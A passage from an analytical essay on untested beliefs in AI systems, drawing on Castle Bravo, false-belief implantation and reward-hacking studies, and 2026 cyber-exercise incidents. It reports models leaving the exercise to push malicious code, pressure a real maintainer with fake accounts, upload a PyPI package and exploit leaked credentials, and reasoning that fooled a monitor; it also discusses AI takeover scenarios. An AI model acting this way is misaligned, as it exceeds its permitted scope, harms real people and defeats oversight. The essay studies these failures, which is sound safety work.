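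Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the more common account, that the miscalculated yield caused the contamination. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the designers had warned the yield could be this high. They also point to a 7-megaton test later in the series, whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. A Bravo explosion of the expected size would therefore still have put fallout on Rongelap and its neighbour Rongerik. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency, so both had a stake in the question, but the measurements of the later cloud support their argument.

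The fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, and the military evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Daigo Fukuryū Maru. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Before anyone had bombs this large, hardly any decision could have depended on how quickly debris falls out of the stratosphere. The belief probably began to guide choices with Ivy Mike, since Bravo's safety plans largely continued the plans for that test. At that stage it resembled the robot's belief about the leaking porch, because people acted on it and didn't see most of what happened. The uneventful outcome made them more confident. Acting on a false belief therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will discover it is false. The first clear evidence against this one came from the Bravo accident.

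### Facts with no task attached

A language model's beliefs can start to guide its behaviour when it connects something it has read with something it is doing, even if it gains no new tools or abilities.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context*, using models that are now very old. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots, including Pangolin, which answered every question in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model a question in English and asked how Pangolin would reply.

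A model trained on each description repeated 300 times did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained model, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 different wordings of each description instead, the score rose to 17%. Even small models could learn to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. When the question named only the company that made the chatbot, the model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best score was 9%.

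A reward made the connection between belief and action much stronger. Berglund and colleagues had a small model write film reviews as Pangolin, an imaginary chatbot, and gave it up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. The prompts never mentioned German. A model that had read a sentence about Pangolin soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German and averaged about 9.2 points, though the sentence had not affected its reviews before the reward. An otherwise similar model that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and averaged about 0.9.

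Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got much larger effects from 24 false facts. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact separately, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to predict the text of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

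The documents contained no instructions for the model, but the false facts in them affected its later work. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the model used the false, higher temperature. The false belief also affected its answers about safety rules in commercial kitchens and bakeries' maintenance budgets. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

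Most of the beliefs survived being challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but this only slightly reduced their belief. When a second model argued against them over four turns and pointed out contradictions, the models usually kept their beliefs. Letting a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering also made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't reward models for criticising their settled beliefs. If so, a model that can reason may still not correct an untested belief unless something prompts it to doubt that belief.

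The failures were mostly among the least plausible facts. The model that believed in the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a belief such as a flat Earth is hard to maintain because it conflicts with so much else. On most measures, the probability that the model gave a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. A classifier that looked for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity missed some of the most plausible claims. So the false beliefs that conflict least with a model's other knowledge were the easiest to implant, and they are also the hardest to correct by inference.

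A belief implanted in this way doesn't always affect behaviour. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated implanted beliefs when asked about them directly, but the beliefs often had no effect on other tasks. The method of implanting also affects how firmly a model holds a belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt supplied, and found that the model was easier to argue out of these than out of facts it had learned from documents.

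### Effects outside the subject of training

Slocum and colleagues chose facts whose consequences they could guess, but other experiments have found effects that would be hard to guess from the training material. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as though it were living in the 19th century. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) also cites this result as a case of narrow training that affected a model's general behaviour.

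Ye and colleagues tested how well people and a language model could predict such effects. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 sets of ordinary-looking training examples, each of which made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many of the sets had the same effect on larger models and models from other developers. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 sets and tried to identify a behaviour that each set had caused. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time.

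Because Ye and colleagues searched for surprising cases, their total doesn't show how common these effects are in normal training. But they also mention an accidental case, in which business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

Effects like these can begin in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened this effect without removing it. Unlike its idle beliefs about eels, a model's belief about how AI systems usually act can guide what it does, because the model is itself an AI system.

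These studies measured behaviour, so we can't always tell whether a belief caused the change. The model trained on bird names may have formed the belief that the year was 1850, or it may have started to imitate the kind of author who uses such names. Either way, the effects of training spread far beyond birds. This kind of spread seems hard to prevent. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which studied how personality traits spread between subjects, found that adjusting the usual training settings generally couldn't limit the spread without also limiting what the model was supposed to learn. Changing only the later layers of the network did reduce the spread.

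### How quickly does correction follow?

Once an idle belief guides a choice, the outcome can show that the belief is false. How much harm it does depends on how soon someone notices the error and whether they can reverse the effects.

| Error | When it shows | When the belief changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot listens too early for a radio echo from the Moon | Within seconds | After a few more attempts | Nothing, since the robot can listen again |
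| The robot leaves a parcel a day on the leaking porch, and the customer complains after two months | After two months | The same day | About 60 wet parcels |
| Planners expect Bravo's debris to stay in the stratosphere | Within hours | Within a week | The islanders' exposure to radiation |

The Bravo planners corrected their belief about the stratosphere much faster than the robot corrected its belief about the porch. They realised almost immediately that the unexpected fallout had come from the top of the cloud, and they had a detailed analysis within a week. But by the time they learned this, people had already been exposed to the radiation.

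Even on the day of the test, the evidence took hours to have any effect. The bomb exploded at 6:45 in the morning, and people on Rongelap noticed a fine powder falling at about ten. An automatic detector on Rongerik went off its scale at 2:50 in the afternoon, and the news reached the command ship at about four. The detector was right, but the commanders waited for more reports because an off-scale reading can mean a broken detector, and this type had often broken before. A cloud-tracking aircraft that was supposed to be near Rongerik had also reported no contamination there, and had found the main cloud where the planners expected it. The aircraft had changed its route and never passed near the island. On Utirik, people were still waiting for evacuation two days after the explosion.

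A delayed effect is also hard to trace to the belief that caused it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learn to cheat often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable could prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting the idea before that training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

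This worked by the usual checks. The model endorsed the idea when asked, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 for models that weren't. The documents had apparently made misbehaviour worse, perhaps by strengthening the link between cheating and bad behaviour that they were meant to break. One test of misbehaviour had already shown a problem before the training on programming problems. But Jose and Stastny could attribute the increase to the documents only because they had trained other models without them. A developer with a single model would have seen the misbehaviour without knowing which of the model's many training texts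 had caused it.

Correcting a belief may not undo the habits it produced. After Berglund and colleagues rewarded their model for writing reviews in German, it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The model had first earned the reward by using the fact that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but it no longer needed that fact to keep writing in German.

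Acting on a false belief may not lead to its correction if the mistake puts the agent out of action. If the delivery robot drives off the quay because it thinks the water is a road, it will be unable to make deliveries the next day or use what it has learned.

### Can any belief be counted on to stay idle?

Suppose each decision an agent makes has a probability *p* of depending on a particular belief, independently of its other decisions. The probability that the belief is still idle after *N* decisions is

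(1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a million, this probability is about 90% after 100,000 decisions, 37% after a million, and less than one in 20,000 after ten million. A delivery robot may never make ten million decisions, but a popular language model can make far more.

An agent with many idle beliefs will probably act on some of them, even if each one is very likely to stay idle. If an agent has 100,000 false idle beliefs, and each has a one in 100 million chance of guiding any given decision, then over a million decisions each belief has about a 1% chance of becoming active. We should therefore expect about 1,000 of them to do so. Real decisions are not independent, and nobody knows the true probabilities, which could change suddenly if the agent got a new job. The example shows only that we could be confident that almost any given belief will stay idle and still expect many to become active.

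An agent may be able to check a belief when it becomes relevant, since checking may then be worth the effort. This protects the agent if it notices that the belief now matters, has some doubt about it, and can check it safely. Slocum and colleagues' models often lacked the doubt. The Bravo planners had some doubt, but they could not fully test their belief without detonating a very large bomb.

Current models sometimes fail to use what they believe, which keeps some false beliefs idle. But we can't rely on this failure as models improve. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at acting on descriptions, and a model that is good at applying its true beliefs in unexpected situations will probably apply its false ones in them too.

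The beliefs most likely to stay idle are those from which nothing useful follows. It is hard to imagine a plan that would fail because the number of living brontosauruses was odd rather than even. But even obscure facts are seldom so irrelevant to action. The population of a village in 1840 could matter to a historian's argument or an estimate of how fast a disease had spread, and Russell imagined a case in which whether he bought a train ticket depended on an execution in 1649.

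If a system reasons widely and takes on new kinds of work, we can't safely assume that a belief with possible practical consequences will stay idle. We can be more confident about a narrower system. The delivery robot's figure for the Moon, for example, will stay idle as long as its owners only let it deliver parcels.

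## Does the untested part matter for safety, or only for accuracy?

The delivery robot's wrong figure for the Moon has never delayed a parcel. If its owners put it in charge of a lunar probe, the first radio echo would arrive earlier or later than the robot predicted and reveal the mistake. Someone could argue from this example that untested beliefs matter only for accuracy. An idle belief doesn't affect what its holder does, so it can't hurt anyone. Once the belief guides a choice, the outcome will show that it is false, and its holder will correct it. On this argument, untested beliefs make an AI less accurate but no more dangerous.

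The first half of the dilemma has a small gap, though it looks true by definition. A belief that is idle for its holder can still guide somebody else. An engineer could copy the robot's figure into a probe that the robot never controls, and the error could wreck the mission without changing any of the robot's choices. The gap is wider for true beliefs, because people may get hurt when a true belief is idle and fails to guide a choice. The second half assumes that correction always comes in time.

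### When correction comes too late

Item 14 of Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* describes an extreme case of late correction, in which an AI might be able to escape its makers' control and kill them. Yudkowsky argues that this option "first gets evaluated for real" when the AI fully expects to win. Researchers can stage something similar with weaker systems, but he expects training against that to produce only local patches, which would break in a much smarter AI.

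He is mainly worried about the AI's goals, but the option also depends on beliefs, such as whether the power stations would keep running without people. An AI may have no reason to use these beliefs until it has the option, and by then a mistake could be permanent. Item 3 makes a similar point about people, who can learn from the failures of weak systems but not from an error that kills everyone.

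The AI in item 14 also estimates the value of information. It acts when it thinks waiting another month probably wouldn't reveal anything that would change its plan. A false belief can distort that estimate, just as being 95% sure of rain gave the robot no reason to read a forecast.

The harm we should expect from an untested false belief is

expected harm = *a* × *L*

where *a* is the probability that the belief becomes active and *L* is the loss before anyone corrects it. *L* is in turn the loss from each use multiplied by the number of uses before correction. Faster correction can reduce the number of uses, but only to one.

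Suppose the robot wrongly believes that an old footbridge over the canal can bear its weight. It has never used the footbridge and would do so only if the main bridge closed. If it ever crosses, the footbridge will collapse onto a passing boat.

| False belief | Chance of guiding a choice | Loss from each use | Uses before correction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The porch at number 9 keeps parcels dry | Certain | $20 | 60 | $1,200 |
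| The footbridge can bear the robot's weight | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000,000 | 1 | $5,000 |

The robot acts on its belief about the porch every day and will probably never act on the one about the footbridge, but the footbridge belief has about four times the expected harm. Its expected harm would still be greater as long as the chance of the robot acting on it was above about 1 in 4,200. If the customer complained the next day instead of after two months, the expected harm from the porch belief would fall to $20. Faster correction can't help with the footbridge, because the robot would learn the truth immediately, but only after the boat had sunk.

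The risk grows with the number of untested beliefs. If 1,000 of them start to guide action, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

These figures are invented, and the method is easy to abuse. If *L* is the death of everyone, almost any value of *a* gives an alarming answer, even for a belief about how many brontosauruses there were. The calculation is useful only when we can describe how the belief could plausibly cause the harm. At Castle Bravo, for example, the belief that debris would stay in the stratosphere did cause harm.

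### Beliefs that no outcome can check

Some false beliefs guide choices indefinitely without producing any sign that they are false. Suppose an AI runs a prawn farm and is certain that prawns feel nothing, so it kills them in the cheapest way. If prawns can suffer, the farm does great harm, but its costs and output still match the AI's predictions. The prawns twitch as they die, but the AI predicted that too, because it thinks the twitch is a reflex.

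Like a belief about whether an AI system is conscious, this one isn't idle, but it goes uncorrected, as idle beliefs do. People can therefore act on it any number of times, and a small loss each time can add up to a very large one.

The AI's trainers could penalise it for cruelty, but that would correct it towards their own opinion about prawns. Yudkowsky warns in item 20 of his list that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, so an AI that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn those errors too.

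In this case a false belief does the same damage as a bad goal. An AI that wanted to prevent suffering but was certain that prawns felt nothing would run the farm the same way as an AI that didn't care about suffering. It would do better if it were less certain. Suppose that stunning a prawn needlessly loses 1 and failing to stun a prawn that can suffer loses 99. By Levinstein's rule for choices between two options, the AI should stun whenever its credence that prawns can suffer is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It doesn't need to know whether prawns can suffer, only to avoid being surer than its evidence allows, though it can't use outcomes on the farm to check whether it is too sure.

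### "This is only a test"

A belief can also be true throughout training and false afterwards. Suppose an AI learns security work entirely on simulated networks. It might come to believe that its training networks are simulated, or that every network it will encounter is. Both beliefs fit everything it observes in training, and acting on either earns the same reward. They lead to different actions only on a real network, where the broader belief could lead the AI to attack real people because it takes them for characters in an exercise.

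Several incidents in 2026 looked like examples of this. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

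Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it believed they weren't real. Anthropic at first gave this explanation for three similar incidents in exercises run by another company. The models in those exercises had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

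In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 could recognise signs that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, and added signs that the target was real. With these signs, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about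 45% of replays, a similar rate to before. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

Harmful behaviour did tend to come with a claim that the setting was fake. Anthropic later ran 150 simulated exercises, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them. In about three-quarters of those cases, it treated the whole setting as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but said that the people were bots or actors. This would fit either a sincere false belief or an excuse.

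In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion would let it carry on with its task. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all for the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

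Another of the bad arguments does look like an old, untested belief that had started to guide action. Mythos 5 sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were synthetic, although it was released in 2026. A model's training text ends before people start using the model, so the model can easily be wrong about the current year. That mistake would seldom spoil a security exercise, but here it helped the model conclude that a real person was fake.

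The role of training is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach conclusions partly because those conclusions help them finish tasks. If so, feedback from consequences was pushing the models' beliefs away from the truth. They admit that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. It did find milder biased reasoning in a few per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate didn't rise during training, and only 0.5% of those episodes contained arguments that the setting wasn't real.

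These findings are evidence against the idea that training rewarded Mythos 5 for calling things fake. They are weaker evidence on whether training failed to correct a belief that everything was a test, because a belief that is never penalised can persist without being rewarded. Neither organisation has shown that training left such a belief in place.

Another report from October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says these had minimal real-world impact. A model could do any of them while knowing the website was real, so they aren't evidence that Claude thought it was in a test.

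Whether or not Mythos 5 believed what it said, its statements could have misled the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a monitoring program on the record of the PyPI incident. When the program could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the program flagged about 50%.

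### A true belief that changes nothing

The institute also tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had the right information. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody was at risk, and in others they asked the model about the maintainer.

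With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack just as often as before, including in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications.

The researchers changed what the model would say about the maintainer and its choices stayed the same, which is close to an experimental version of the definition of an idle belief. What the model said was correct for the situation in the summary. The first half of the dilemma fails for true beliefs because, although an idle belief does no harm by being there, this one could have prevented harm if it had guided the model's choice. Greater accuracy wouldn't have helped, since the belief was already accurate.

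The result extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the institute's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. But the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three of the models.

The models may also have had no belief about harm while they were working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of the models may have formed an opinion only when asked, like the people who described how they catch a ball.

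Instructions had more effect than facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", attacks fell from 25 of 25 replays to 3 of 25. Anthropic found that timing also mattered. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. This might explain why a plain statement that the host was real stopped the upload in Anthropic's replays, while the institute's clarifications, in a long summary, did not stop the attack. If so, the same belief can guide a choice at one moment and be idle a few steps later.

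### When false beliefs make an AI safer

A defender of the dilemma can reply that a careful agent will check a belief before doing anything irreversible. If the robot thinks the footbridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, the expected loss from crossing is $5,000, so it should pay an engineer $100 to inspect it first. But if the robot puts the chance at one in a million, the expected loss is only $5, and it will cross without an inspection.

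The incidents Anthropic studied included some partial successes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly decided it was connected to a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped its attack. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often in replays that included hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

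False beliefs can also make a dangerous plan fail. If a plan has ten steps, and each depends on a different untested belief with a 90% chance of being true, the plan has about a 35% chance of working. An AI that wrongly expected to defeat its makers might try too early, and its failure would warn them. Like its makers, the AI in item 14 can't practise the real thing.

But a plan can fail and still hurt people. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out, and by then it had already broken into the security company's database.

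A false belief might even protect people by keeping an AI cautious. An AI that overestimates how closely people are watching may never misbehave, and so never learn, by getting away with it, that its belief is false.

The institute's other results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also identified the exercise as a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing such tests.

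A model may attack if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise but hold back if it thinks someone is testing its character. The suspicion of a character test was correct in the institute's simulations, but it would often be false if the model carried it into its ordinary work. The model might then behave well only for as long as it held the false belief. That safety would be fragile, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to lose false beliefs as it gets better at thinking.

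### Do capabilities still generalize further than alignment?

Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment depends partly on the idea that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. If much of an AI's world model escapes correction, its capabilities might generalize as poorly as he expects its alignment to.

He has a good reply for most idle beliefs. In item 22, on MIRI's website, he argues that capabilities carry over to new situations because general intelligence has a fairly simple core that works in many environments. He thinks alignment has no such core. The population of a village in 1840 isn't part of the core of intelligence, and an engineer who gets the date of the Battle of Hastings wrong is no worse at engineering. Errors like these have almost nothing to do with capability, so they don't count against his claim.

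The reply works less well for beliefs that a new task depends on. If the robot took over a lunar probe, it would do the job badly until it learned the right distance. A capable AI can usually learn from early mistakes, but not if the first mistake is final. Uncorrected beliefs therefore weaken Yudkowsky's claim most for actions that an AI can't rehearse, such as an attempt to defeat its makers.

He might answer with his argument in item 11 that an AI capable of building advanced nanotechnology must be able to do it without a million failed attempts, because that many would be impractical. An AI whose untested beliefs were too poor for this wouldn't be the dangerous AI he has in mind. This seems right as a description of what a dangerous AI would have to be like, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

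Some optimists argue the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Language models learn a great deal about people from text, and an AI with a robust motive to be helpful could act on it in situations very unlike its training. Pessimists doubt that the motive would survive if the AI kept learning by itself and changing its ideas and options. They add that evidence from current models can't settle the question, because those models don't yet learn this way.

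Anthropic's investigation partly supports the optimists. In its simulated tests, biased reasoning was less common in the newest models than in Mythos 5 and most older ones, even though the company hadn't tracked it closely while training them. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning in test scenarios outside the training. So general training for good behaviour seems to have improved how these models treat evidence.

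An AI's good behaviour depends on its beliefs, though the debate over whether capabilities or good behaviour generalizes further tends to count beliefs as capabilities. A well-meaning AI has to know which beings can suffer and whether the person it is dealing with is real. Success at a task tests only the beliefs that success depends on, and malicious code runs the same way whether its victim is real or simulated. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. None of these steps was itself harmful, but they show that a question can be irrelevant to the task and still matter a great deal to the people affected.

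Uncorrected beliefs therefore undermine Yudkowsky's premise more than his conclusion. If an AI's false beliefs about other people's safety are less likely to be corrected than those about its own task, its capabilities could still generalize further than its good behaviour, even if its goals were harmless. Training can correct the neglected beliefs, but only if someone thinks to test them. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.
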